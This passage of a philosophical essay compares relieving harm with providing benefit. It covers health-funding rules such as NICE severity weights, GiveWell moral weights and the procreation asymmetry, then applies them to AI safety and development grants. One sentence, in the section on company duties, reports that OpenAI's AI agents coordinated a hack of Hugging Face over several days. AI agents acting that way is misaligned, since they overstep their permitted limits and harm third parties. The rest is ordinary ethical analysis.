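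People usually give suffering more weight than happiness when they have to trade one against the other, but how much more depends on the question, ranging from no difference to an infinite one. The buttons probably raise the ratio because pushing one makes the participant responsible for the suffering. A funder choosing between R and B causes no suffering, so the questions without buttons are closer to its choice. But those questions are also about which worlds should exist, not whom to help.

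Surveys like these can show how common a judgement is and whether people still make it when irrelevant details change, but not whether it is correct. In another experiment, participants compared a population of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the larger population, which has a better average, even when told to reflect carefully. Few philosophers would conclude from this that adding 1,000 people in near-maximal agony improves the world.

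### Loss aversion and the disease problem

Another objection to prioritizing relief is that the preference may reflect loss aversion, the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. If that reaction depends on how someone describes a choice rather than on what is at stake, it seems a poor basis for morality.

In a classic experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group read that under programme C, 400 people would die, while programme D had a one-third chance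 that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Of this group, 78 per cent chose D. A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. Most people avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about deaths.

In *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory* (1998), Tamara Horowitz uses this research against Warren Quinn's defence of the distinction between killing and letting die. In one of Quinn's cases, rescuers can save either five people or one person somewhere else. In another, they can save the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people think the rescuers may save the five in the first case but not in the second. Horowitz suggests that we see the death of the person on the road as a loss because we think of him as starting out alive, but see saving the people awaiting rescue as a gain because we think of them as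 already lost. If so, the intuitions come from loss aversion and do not support a moral distinction.

Kamm replied in the same year that the distinction between losing something and failing to gain it does not match the distinction between harming and not aiding. This seems right, because a man who drowns when nobody throws him a rope loses his life, as does a man who is run over. If people judge the two deaths differently, the reason can't simply be that one is a loss. Horowitz could answer that these judgements depend on how people think of each death, but she would then need evidence of how they think of it other than the judgements she is trying to explain.

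Horowitz and Kamm were arguing about killing, so their dispute does not directly concern R and B. Whether loss aversion explains a preference for R depends on the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, from choices about money, that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that gains and losses of size *x* count in proportion to *x* to the power of 0.88. Nobody knows whether these figures hold for well-being, but they show how much the reference point matters:

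| Reference point | R | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's present level | 412 | 1,000 |
| The neutral level | 864 | 735 |

If people compare each outcome with the present, both projects provide gains, so loss aversion doesn't favour R. It favours R only if people think of patients below zero, even those born ill, as having lost something.

Someone who prefers R because of the neutral level isn't making the mistake people make in the disease problem. A and C are two descriptions of the same outcome, but a life below zero differs from a life above it however they are described. The debunking argument would be stronger if people supported R less when they read that the same patients "gain" five units instead of "escaping" five units of illness. It would also be stronger if people cared much more about patients who would fall from −1 to −6 without treatment than about patients already at −6,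 since both groups would end the year at −1 with treatment and at −6 without it.

### How NICE weighs severity

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which new treatments are worth their cost. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year at half that quality is half. According to its manual, NICE normally accepts treatments that cost less than £25,000 per QALY gained, and needs an increasingly strong case above £35,000. The government raised the range to these figures in 2026, and NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result.

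NICE gives extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions. It measures severity by how much future health patients lose under current treatment, compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population. If *Qₕ* is the number of QALYs the general population can expect and *Qc* is the number the patients can expect, then:

absolute shortfall = *Qₕ* − *Qc*

proportional shortfall = (*Qₕ* − *Qc*) / *Qₕ*

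| Weight per QALY | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) illustrates the measures with patients aged 20 whose condition halves their quality of life and means they will die at 70. Without it, they would live to 80 in full health. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, so their absolute shortfall is 35 and their proportional shortfall is about 0.58. But NICE also discounts future health by 3.5 per cent a year, which reduces the absolute shortfall to about 14. The weight is therefore 1.2 rather than the 1.7 that the undiscounted shortfall would give.

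Older patients find it harder to qualify by the absolute measure because they have fewer QALYs left to lose. In another of Wailoo's examples, the patients are 62 on average, and similar people in the general population can expect only about 12 discounted QALYs. Even a condition that killed these patients at once would barely reach the first cut-off on the absolute measure, though it would get the highest weight on the proportional one.

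The weights can make NICE prefer a smaller gain in health. For example, if two treatments each cost £4 million, NICE could prefer one that gives patients with a very severe condition 100 QALYs in total over one that gives patients with a milder condition 110.

| | S | M |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 100 | 110 |
| Cost per QALY | £40,000 | £36,364 |
| Severity weight | 1.7 | 1 |
| Weighted QALYs | 170 | 110 |
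| Cost per weighted QALY | £23,529 | £36,364 |

NICE would normally recommend S but would need a special case to recommend M, although M produces more health for the same money. Funding S would also reduce the population's overall health, because spending the £4 million elsewhere in the health service would produce more QALYs (160 at £25,000 per QALY, or about 114 at £35,000). NICE accepts that its weights can lead to such recommendations, and says there are ethical and moral reasons to value these patients' gains more highly.

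NICE introduced the weights in 2022 to replace an earlier rule that gave extra weight to some treatments for people near the end of life, and it designed them to cost the same overall. NICE's review of the change found that the average weight had stayed very similar. The figure of 1.7 therefore depends heavily on what the old rule cost, and it doesn't establish how much more the weighted health gains are worth. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care have commissioned a larger study of public preferences that could inform the weights.

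The rule is closer to priority for the worse off than to a harm weight. Once a group of patients qualifies, every QALY they gain gets the same weight, whether it comes from less pain or from extra years of life. But the weight depends only on future health, so patients who have been ill since childhood get no more weight than patients who fell ill yesterday and have the same outlook. The weight rises in steps, so a patient group with a proportional shortfall of 0.95 gets about 42 per cent more weight per QALY than one with a shortfall of 0.94. Zero on the QALY scale has no special role in the rule, although states below it count as worse than being dead.

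NICE has a different rule for some treatments for very rare diseases. It gives them no severity weight, but it can count their QALYs up to three times as much if each patient gains a lot. Ten patients who each gained 30 QALYs would count for 900, while thirty patients who each gained 10 would count for 300, though both groups gain 300 in total. This resembles the idea that people with more at stake have stronger claims, except that NICE still adds up the gains of different patients.

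### The Dutch rule

The Netherlands gives severity more weight than England does. Its national health care institute, Zorginstituut Nederland, uses proportional shortfall alone. *Kosteneffectiviteit in de praktijk* (2015) set a maximum of €20,000 per QALY for shortfalls between 0.1 and 0.4, €50,000 for those up to 0.7 and €80,000 for anything higher. Patients who lose 80 per cent of their expected health are in the top Dutch band, but in England they get no extra weight unless their absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs.

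These agencies don't fund parks, and a QALY isn't the same as a unit of well-being. But if R's units were given England's highest severity weight, 1.7, R would total 850 and B would still be ahead with 1,000. If they were given a weight of four, as in the Dutch comparison, R would be ahead with 2,000. The two official bodies both give priority to severe illness, but they have chosen figures on opposite sides of the break-even weight.

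### How GiveWell compares lives with incomes

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, compares programmes that save lives with programmes that reduce poverty, using numbers it calls moral weights. In the weights it adopted in 2020, doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and preventing the death of a child under five counts as a little under 120. GiveWell based these weights mainly on a survey of its donors and partly on a survey of people with very low incomes in Kenya and Ghana.

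Suppose a $1 million grant for malaria nets would prevent 200 deaths. If preventing a death counts as 120 units and doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as one, the grant would be worth 24,000 units. An income programme would have to double consumption for 2,400 people for ten years to match it.

This comparison doesn't include a harm weight. Both programmes help people who are badly off, and GiveWell only needs to know how much each outcome is worth. It doesn't need to decide whether escaping poverty is relief or benefit, or whether death is a harm or the loss of future goods.

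GiveWell's method strongly favours poor people because it measures benefits in doublings of consumption. An extra $300 a year for someone who lives on $300 counts as much as an extra $30,000 for someone who lives on $30,000. The usual justification is that money does more for people who have less of it. This is a claim about the size of the benefit, so a funder could accept it and still give every unit of well-being the same moral weight.

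### Where the neutral level lies

Some researchers prefer to compare programmes by their effects on life satisfaction, which people usually report on a scale from 0 to 10. The unit is one point for one person for one year. To compare improving lives with saving them, a funder also has to know which point on the scale is neutral.

For example, suppose one project would save a child who would live another 50 years at 4.5, and another would treat 100 people for depression and make each of them one point more satisfied for a year and a half. The treatment is worth 150 points wherever neutral is. The value of saving the child is 50 × (4.5 − the neutral level):

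| Neutral level | Saving the child | Treating depression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 150 |
| 1 | 175 | 150 |
| 2 | 125 | 150 |
| 4 | 25 | 150 |

The ranking changes at a neutral level of 1.5, which is within the range of existing estimates. The British Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) treats a life satisfaction of about 1 as equivalent to being dead. A small British survey by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues in 2018 put the neutral level at about 2. In *The Elephant in the Bednet* (2022), the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effects on well-being, found that the neutral level and how bad death is could together determine whether malaria nets did more good than group therapy for depression.

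Surveys that ask when people would rather be dead may also put the neutral level too low, because a person may prefer to go on living even if her life isn't good for her. For example, a parent whose years contain more bad than good may want to live for her children's sake.

The neutral level matters to a funder who uses a harm weight, even when a project saves no lives. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* takes the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found, applies it to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report, and concludes that the world's total is negative. That conclusion depends on the neutral level as well as the weight, because no weight can make the total negative if nobody is below neutral.

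## Which AI projects relieve harm and which provide benefit

Foundations that fund AI work often separate safety projects, which aim to lower the chance or severity of harm from AI systems, from development projects, which aim to build AI systems or put them to good use. This distinction doesn't match the one between relieving harm and providing pure benefit. If all safety projects relieved harm and all development projects provided pure benefit, anyone who prioritizes relieving harm would have a reason to fund safety first.

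The OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, pays for both kinds of work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen 2026) describes one of its development grants, which will help the University of North Carolina collect data from hundreds of tumours so that researchers can use AI to design better cancer vaccines for individual patients. If this works, it will relieve illness at least as bad as that of R's patients. By contrast, a safety team that stopped an AI shopping assistant from overcharging billionaires by a few dollars would avert no harm on Shiffrin's account.

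### O'Keefe on benefits and alignment

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI, made an early distinction of this kind between "AI benefits" and AI alignment. O'Keefe uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of what alignment can mean: an AI system might follow someone's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences or interests, or it might follow moral values. In every sense but the last, a system could be perfectly aligned with one person and do nothing for anyone else. O'Keefe adds that a system can be beneficial without being well aligned. For example, one that often misread its users' requests might still find a useful drug.

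His "benefits" include relief as well as pure benefit, since the main aim is to maximise well-being. He also wants them to reach people fairly and broadly, and notes that extra income probably adds less to well-being as people get richer. The point about income, like GiveWell's use of doublings in consumption, concerns the size of the benefit.

The OpenAI Foundation divides its own work in a similar way. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, says the Foundation aims to help people use AI to solve hard problems and to prepare society for the new problems AI brings. Its work on Alzheimer's disease belongs to the first aim, although Alzheimer's is clearly a harm. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish AI as a tool for charities and public services from AI as a cause for them to work on. Their examples of AI as a tool include deciding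 who most urgently needs housing services and predicting which donors will give. The first can relieve harm directly, while the second only helps raise money for whatever the charity does.

### Five kinds of project

The accounts of harm classify the main kinds of AI project as follows.

| Project | Counterfactual account | Historical account | Non-comparative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for treating disease | Benefit | Relief for people who were once healthier, benefit for people born ill | Relief |
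| AI that raises the incomes or learning of people already well off | Benefit | Benefit, unless it makes up for a loss | Pure benefit |
| Protection against misuse and accidents | Benefit | Averts harm | Averts harm if the victims would end up in a bad state |
| Preventing extinction, for people alive at the time | Benefit, if their futures would be good | Disputed | Averts harm, on an extended view of a life |
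| Preventing suffering in AI systems | Benefit to systems that would exist anyway | Averts harm only if the systems would otherwise become worse off | Averts harm |

As with R and B, the counterfactual account doesn't help a funder who wants to put relief first, and the non-comparative account fits ordinary usage best.

The classification also depends on who uses the technology. An AI tutor that helps comfortable students learn slightly faster provides pure benefit. The same tutor might relieve harm if it taught reading to a child who would otherwise never learn. On the historical account, it might also relieve harm for a translator who lost half her income to AI and used the tutor to retrain, even if she was still well off.

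Protection against misuse and accidents is hard to classify. Suppose someone uses AI to design a pathogen, and the illness would take a person from +4 to −6 for the year. With the baseline at the neutral level, preventing it averts 6 units of negative well-being and preserves 4 units of positive well-being, so at a harm weight of *w* it is worth 6*w* + 4. Now suppose a cyberattack on a town's power supply would take 1,000 people from +5 to +4. Preventing the attack has the same figures as building the park, so all 1,000 units count as benefit. The historical and hybrid accounts instead count the residents' loss as a harm. A funder who gives extra weight to relieving harm has to decide whether to give it to preventing losses among people who would still be comfortable.

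### Relieving harm now and preventing it later

In August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, which helps people get treatment for hepatitis C. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* reports that this was the Foundation's largest gift up to mid-September. It is one of the Foundation's closest grants to R, whose patients are also already ill.

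Much medical research is closer to prevention. Another Foundation grant supports OpenADMET, which will create open datasets to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes a drug. Mahajan and Trefethen say 90 per cent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because these properties are hard to predict. Better predictions might lead to better drugs in ten or twenty years, but many of the people who would take them are healthy today. A funder who wants to help people already ill would often do better to pay for existing treatments than for AI research.

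Other safety work concerns people who are using AI now. Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation will pay for independent research on how AI affects young people's learning, development and relationships. Its biosecurity work combines present and future concerns. The Foundation favours measures that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, and these would also help against outbreaks unrelated to AI.

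An impartial allocator has no reason to care less about a harm just because it lies in the future, but a possible harm may never happen. Suppose an accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening would leave 50,000 people at −6, and a safety project would ensure that they ended up at −1 instead. The project's expected relief is 2,500 units, five times that of R, but there is a 99 per cent chance that it will relieve nothing. As with the vaccine, whether the people at risk have strong enough claims to compete with R's patients depends on whether the funder judges claims before or after the outcome is known.

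The figure of 1 per cent is also much less reliable than the figures for a common disease, which come from records of past patients. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the risks that concern AI safety funders may appear only in the future, so funders get little feedback on whether their strategies work. This is a reason to be less confident about the size of the benefit, but it doesn't show that the benefit is smaller, because the true risk could be higher than the estimate.

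### What extinction would do

Some safety projects aim to reduce the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent all later human lives, most of which might be good and some of which would almost certainly be bad. A funder needs to assess these effects separately.

Whether preventing extinction relieves harm depends partly on whether death is a harm or only the loss of future benefits. Anyone who thinks that a malaria charity relieves harm when it saves a child's life should say the same about saving people from extinction. Dying might also be painful or frightening, and preventing that pain or fear relieves harm if anything does.

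The later lives are different because the people who would have lived them never exist if extinction happens. They are not in a bad state, they don't become worse off than they were, and on most views they have no level of well-being to compare with the one they would have had, so it is hard to say that extinction harms them. If saving humanity benefits them by allowing them to live good lives, the benefit is pure. But preventing extinction also allows some bad lives, and these do involve harm.

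### The procreation asymmetry

Many people think there is a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but little or no reason to create someone just because her life would be good. Jan Narveson discussed this idea in 1967, and Jeff McMahan later named it the Asymmetry, which philosophers also call the procreation asymmetry. McMahan's version is about our reasons for having children. In Nils Holtug's version, which is about the value of outcomes, adding bad lives makes an outcome worse but adding good lives does not make it better.

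To see how much this matters, suppose that extinction would kill 100 people, each of whom would otherwise gain another 40 units of well-being over the rest of their life. It would also prevent 1,000 later lives, of which 950 would have lifetime totals of +40 and 50 would have totals of −40. A project that prevents extinction then has these values:

| How future lives count | People alive now | Future lives | Total |
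|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad lives count fully | +4,000 | +36,000 | +40,000 |
| Good lives count a tenth as much as bad ones | +4,000 | +1,800 | +5,800 |
| Only bad lives count | +4,000 | −2,000 | +2,000 |
| Neither counts | +4,000 | 0 | +4,000 |

If only bad lives count, the future counts against the project even though 95 per cent of future people would have good lives, and it counts more heavily the longer humanity lasts. With 3,000 future lives in the same proportions, the total would be −2,000, so preventing extinction would make things worse overall. But if good lives count fully, a longer future makes the project better.

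McMahan's formulation allows that there may be a weak reason to create a good life. A weak reason could be enough here, because good lives outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1 in the example. The future therefore counts in favour of the project if a good life has more than a nineteenth of the weight of an equally bad one. Holtug's "weak asymmetry" is only the claim that preventing a life at −*n* is better than creating one at +*n*, so many good lives can still outweigh a few bad ones.

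Narveson defends the stronger asymmetry by arguing that a miserable child will have a justified complaint against whoever created her, but if we don't create a happy child, there is nobody to complain. Timothy Sprigge replies that a happy child would equally have a reason to be grateful. A defender of the asymmetry could say that we ought to avoid giving people grounds for complaint but have no duty to give them grounds for gratitude. That is plausible for parents, who give up a lot to raise a child and have a right to decide whether to do so. It is less convincing for an impartial allocator, which has to compare outcomes and doesn't need to raise anybody.

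Derek Parfit showed that a principle about whom an act affects can give the same result. On his Narrow Principle, it is wrong, other things being equal, to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. The principle therefore counts against creating a wretched child, for whom life would be bad, but doesn't forbid declining to create a happy child, since that isn't bad for anyone who ever lives.

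Holtug objects with a case about the last people on Earth, who will be equally happy whether or not they have children. If they do, billions of happy people will live, along with a few miserable ones. If only the miserable lives count, the last people ought to let humanity end. Many people find the same conclusion hard to accept in Mogensen's threshold view, but here it follows even if the miserable lives are only slightly bad. This seems a good reason to give the happy lives some weight.

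Someone who accepts the strong asymmetry can still support work to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Killing everyone would violate their rights, and the loss to people alive now might outweigh the suffering in future bad lives that extinction would prevent. Extinction also might not prevent all future suffering, because wild animals would remain, and so might AI systems, some of which might be able to suffer.

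Preferring R to B doesn't commit a funder to the procreation asymmetry, because neither creates anyone. A funder could give relief and benefit equal weight for people who will exist anyway and still think that creating happy people has no value. It could also use a harm weight of 3 and count good future lives fully, which would make the future in the example worth 38,000 − 6,000 = 32,000 units.

### Suffering in AI systems

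Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer now or will be able to later. If they can, an allocator that impartially considers everyone affected has to include them. Preventing their suffering doesn't fit the usual definition of a safety project, which covers harm caused by AI systems rather than harm to them, but the same funders often support both kinds of work.

Developers might change systems that will exist anyway so that they suffer less, which is like treating R's patients. Or they might decide not to build systems that would suffer, which is like not creating a miserable child. The second kind of project relies on the half of the procreation asymmetry that almost everyone accepts, that there is a reason not to create a life of misery. But on the historical account, a system that suffered from its first moment would not be in a harmed state, just as a patient born ill would not be.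 This could apply to every system a project tries to protect.

A development project to create AI systems with very good lives would provide only pure benefit. Under the strong asymmetry, it would have no value for those systems' sake, however many there were. If good lives count fully, it could be worth more than any of the other projects. A funder's view about whether to create happy people could therefore matter as much for AI development as for AI safety.

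### A company's duty and a funder's reason

A company that releases a dangerous system puts people at risk, so its duty not to cause harm gives it a reason to pursue safety. A funder deciding whether to pay for safety research lacks this reason, because declining would leave people at the same risk as before. The company's reason applies whether or not relieving harm has any priority over providing benefit.

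Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish these reasons for people who build and deploy AI. They adapt four principles from medical ethics: beneficence; non-maleficence, which in their version forbids only unjustified harm; justice, which concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the risks; and respect for human autonomy. Their main example is a robo-taxi service in a city centre, where passengers might gain a cheap and convenient ride while pedestrians who never use the service bear some of the risk. A large total gain for passengers would not by itself justify the service, because Porter and colleagues ask whether any affected group could reasonably object to it.

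The word "unjustified" has to allow some risk, since no taxi is perfectly safe. But a company that releases a system likely to injure people can't defend itself by citing a larger benefit to others. Its choice resembles Project C, which gives 1,000 people a park by poisoning the water of 100 others. A funder that supports an AI tutor instead of safety research makes a choice more like Project B.

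Misuse complicates the comparison. Zaremba says that tools which speed up biological research could also make it easier to create harmful pathogens. If a criminal uses a company's system to do this, the criminal causes the harm most directly. But a company that could have foreseen the misuse and left out the dangerous feature is more responsible than a funder that had no part in building the system.

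Companies may also owe something for harm they have already caused. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions that OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a hack of another AI company, Hugging Face, over several days. If the hack did damage, OpenAI may have to make up for it. An unconnected foundation has no such obligation, although it could have other reasons to help prevent another hack.

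The OpenAI Foundation is harder to place. It describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently of the company, but IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) says that the nonprofit kept control of the for-profit business under the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the Foundation can influence how OpenAI builds and releases its systems, it isn't simply an impartial funder, and it shares some of the company's duty not to cause harm. Grants for safety research wouldn't fulfil that duty, since paying for better indoor air filters, for example, doesn't entitle anyone to release a system that helps people design pathogens.

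Other funders can become involved in development too. Campos and Schiff report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's organisation. Thiel then became DeepMind's first investor. A donor who finances both safety research and the companies that create the risk has reasons to support safety beyond those of someone who only funds the research.

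### How current funders divide their money

In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation said that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. Its largest announcements since then include these:

| Programme | Amount | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| First life sciences grants, focused on Alzheimer's (April) | $100 million | Relief, mostly later |
| AI Resilience (June) | More than $130 million, in grants it was finalising | Prevention of possible harm |
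| Hepatitis C treatment (August) | $100 million | Relief now |
| Public Data for Health (September) | More than $125 million | Relief, mostly later |
| People-First AI Fund (October) | $50 million | Relief and pure benefit |

Health accounts for about $325 million of this, two and a half times as much as resilience. The list is incomplete, since IT之家 reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Zaremba says the Foundation expects to spend $25 billion on health and resilience in the years ahead, but does not say how it will divide the money between them.

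The People-First AI Fund combines relief and benefit in one programme. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million. Some help people find housing or claim disability benefits, and others run arts programmes or local news services. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, a first round gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025 and another $9.5 million later.

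Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its biosecurity grants also rose, from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by its 2026 update.

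AI safety received roughly a third of Coefficient Giving's funding in 2025, which totalled over $1 billion according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The organisation also funds malaria prevention, better conditions for farm animals, housing reform and economic growth. In 2026 it invited proposals on how advances in AI can improve health and well-being, especially in poorer countries. It planned to spend $10–30 million on research, policy and related work, but not on developing new AI tools, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). This work aims partly to prevent harm from AI and partly to make sure its benefits reach people who are badly off.

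Smaller funds add several hundred million dollars. The *ai safety funder bulletin* collects estimates for eleven AI safety funders, which total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, may direct $350 million in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Several of these funders support more than safety in the narrow sense. Longview has a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic Ventures supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants off-switches and liability laws for AI, but his priorities also include AI for health care.

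These funders all choose causes rather than dividing their budgets between relief and pure benefit. Most of the causes involve people or animals who are badly off or at risk of becoming so. Projects like B get little of the money, perhaps because companies can already make a profit by selling AI products to people who are well off.

Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. It applies this within causes and only sometimes across them. To apply it to both malaria nets and extinction risk, it would have to decide how much value to place on a good future life.

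## Choosing between AI safety and AI development projects

Safety projects and development projects can both relieve harm, so a funder has to compare individual projects rather than the two categories. In a hypothetical comparison, three projects cost the same.

| Project | What it does | Gain per person | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Lowers by 1 in 100,000 the chance that AI kills 8 billion people | 30 units, if it makes the difference | 2.4 million |
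| T | Uses AI to treat 100,000 severely ill people, raising them from −10 to 0 for a year | 10 units | 1 million |
| G | Gives 40 million well-off people a slightly better AI assistant | 0.1 unit | 4 million |

S prevents 80,000 deaths on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody and has only a tiny chance of saving everybody. Each death would deprive the person of 30 units over the rest of her life. T is similar to R, and G is like B but larger and spread more thinly.

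The table below gives each project's value in millions of units, counting only people alive now.

| | S | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Harm weight of 5, death as lost good | 2.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Harm weight of 5, death as harm | 12 | 5 | 4 |

Each project ranks first in one case. If death only deprives people of future goods, neither S nor G relieves any harm, so S cannot rank above G however much weight relieving harm is given. If death is itself a harm, S ranks above T at every weight. Calling death a harm therefore moves S from last place to first, even though the question can seem to be only about words.

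On the priority view, using the same curve as for R and B at k = 0.1, T scores about 172,000. G scores 241,000 if its users are at +5 but only 146,000 if they are at +10. If each person S saves would have 30 more years at +1, and the funder treats being dead as zero, S scores about 228,000 when the curve is applied to each year and 76,000 when it is applied once to the whole 30 units. A funder that accepts the priority view therefore has to choose the period over which to apply the curve before it can rank a project that saves lives.

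Comparing individual claims favours T. Judged beforehand, the strength of each person's claim is 0.0003 for S, 0.1 for G and 10 for T. S's claims are more than 30,000 times weaker than T's. G's claims are a hundredth as strong as T's, so the comparison favours T over G unless the standard of relevance is very lax.

Judging claims by what will happen helps the argument for S less than it helped the argument for the vaccine, which was almost certain to prevent about 500 cases. With S, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that 8 billion people have claims of 30 each, and otherwise nobody has a claim. The funder still needs a rule for weighing an unlikely outcome against a likely one. If it multiplies the claims by their probability, it gets the plain sum of 2.4 million again.

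### Future people and Bostrom's argument for safety

S also makes it more likely that later generations will exist. Suppose that if humanity survives, 80 billion more people will live, 95 per cent of them with lifetime totals of +30 and 5 per cent with totals of −30. S then adds 22.8 million expected units of good lives and 1.2 million of bad ones. Its value in millions, treating the deaths of people alive now as lost good, is:

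| How future lives count | Harm weight of 1 | Harm weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Good and bad lives both count | 24 | 19.2 |
| Only bad lives count | 1.2 | −3.6 |

If good future lives count fully, S ranks far above T and G whether the harm weight is 1 or 5. On the strong procreation asymmetry, where only bad lives count, S comes second at a weight of 1 and is worse than doing nothing at a weight of 5. The harm weight matters much less here than whether creating good lives has value.

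The best-known argument of this kind assumes a far larger future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ biological humans, so each second's delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should still accept very long delays to reduce existential risk, even though these losses seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by decades at most. If a settled future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

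The argument assumes that most future lives would be worth living, that their value keeps adding up however many there are, and that distance in time doesn't reduce it much. It also assumes that a funder has reason to create good lives. Bostrom says that without this assumption, extinction would still be bad because it would take perhaps 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. People alive today might also want faster progress, because some of them could live to benefit from it.

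### Improving the future or securing it

*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by William MacAskill and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, questions whether survival should be the main aim even for funders who care about the far future. It treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do, measured as a share of the best future we could achieve.

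Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but if it survives it would achieve only 10 per cent of what it could. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. On these numbers, better institutions, better values or fair treatment of AI systems could add much more than preventing extinction.

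The result depends on the assumption that a surviving humanity would achieve only 10 per cent of what it could. If it would achieve 90 per cent, securing survival would add 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08. The calculation also compares how much each problem matters but leaves out how much a grant could do about it. Nobody has much evidence about which actions today would improve life in a thousand years.

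A funder that gives priority to relief has a further reason for doubt. Some of the gap between a mediocre future and the best one may be suffering, but much of it could be people doing well who could have done far better. Closing that part of the gap provides pure benefit, as G does. At a harm weight of 10, the benefit would have to be ten times as large as an improvement that only relieved suffering to count as much. Someone who gives suffering lexical priority would work on this part only after preventing all the suffering that has priority.

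### Risks of vast future suffering

Other researchers want to prevent futures that are much worse than extinction. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue that people concerned with the long-term future should try to prevent enormous amounts of suffering, as well as ensure that there is a future. Advanced AI could cause such suffering if, for instance, it created huge numbers of minds that could suffer and nobody protected them.

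A fourth invented project makes the comparison with S easier. It lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10 million. In that disaster, 8 billion people would each suffer enough to lower their lifetime totals by 3,000 units, all of it below zero. The project's expected total is 800 × 3,000 = 2.4 million, and each person's claim beforehand is 0.0003, both the same as for S. But all of its value is relief. At a harm weight of 5, it is worth 12 million, more than T or G. S can equal it only if death counts as harm.

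Lexical priority for extreme suffering changes the ranking again. If the threshold is at −5 for a year, T is certain to lift 100,000 people out of extreme suffering, so it beats G however large G is. If the threshold is at −15, T's patients don't qualify, and only the fourth project is certain to be aimed at suffering that has priority. Once future people count, S's ranking is uncertain, because it prevents deaths but also makes possible some lives that may include extreme suffering. On the threshold view about lives that Mogensen discusses, even one life with extreme suffering would make the whole future worse than no future, however good the other lives were.

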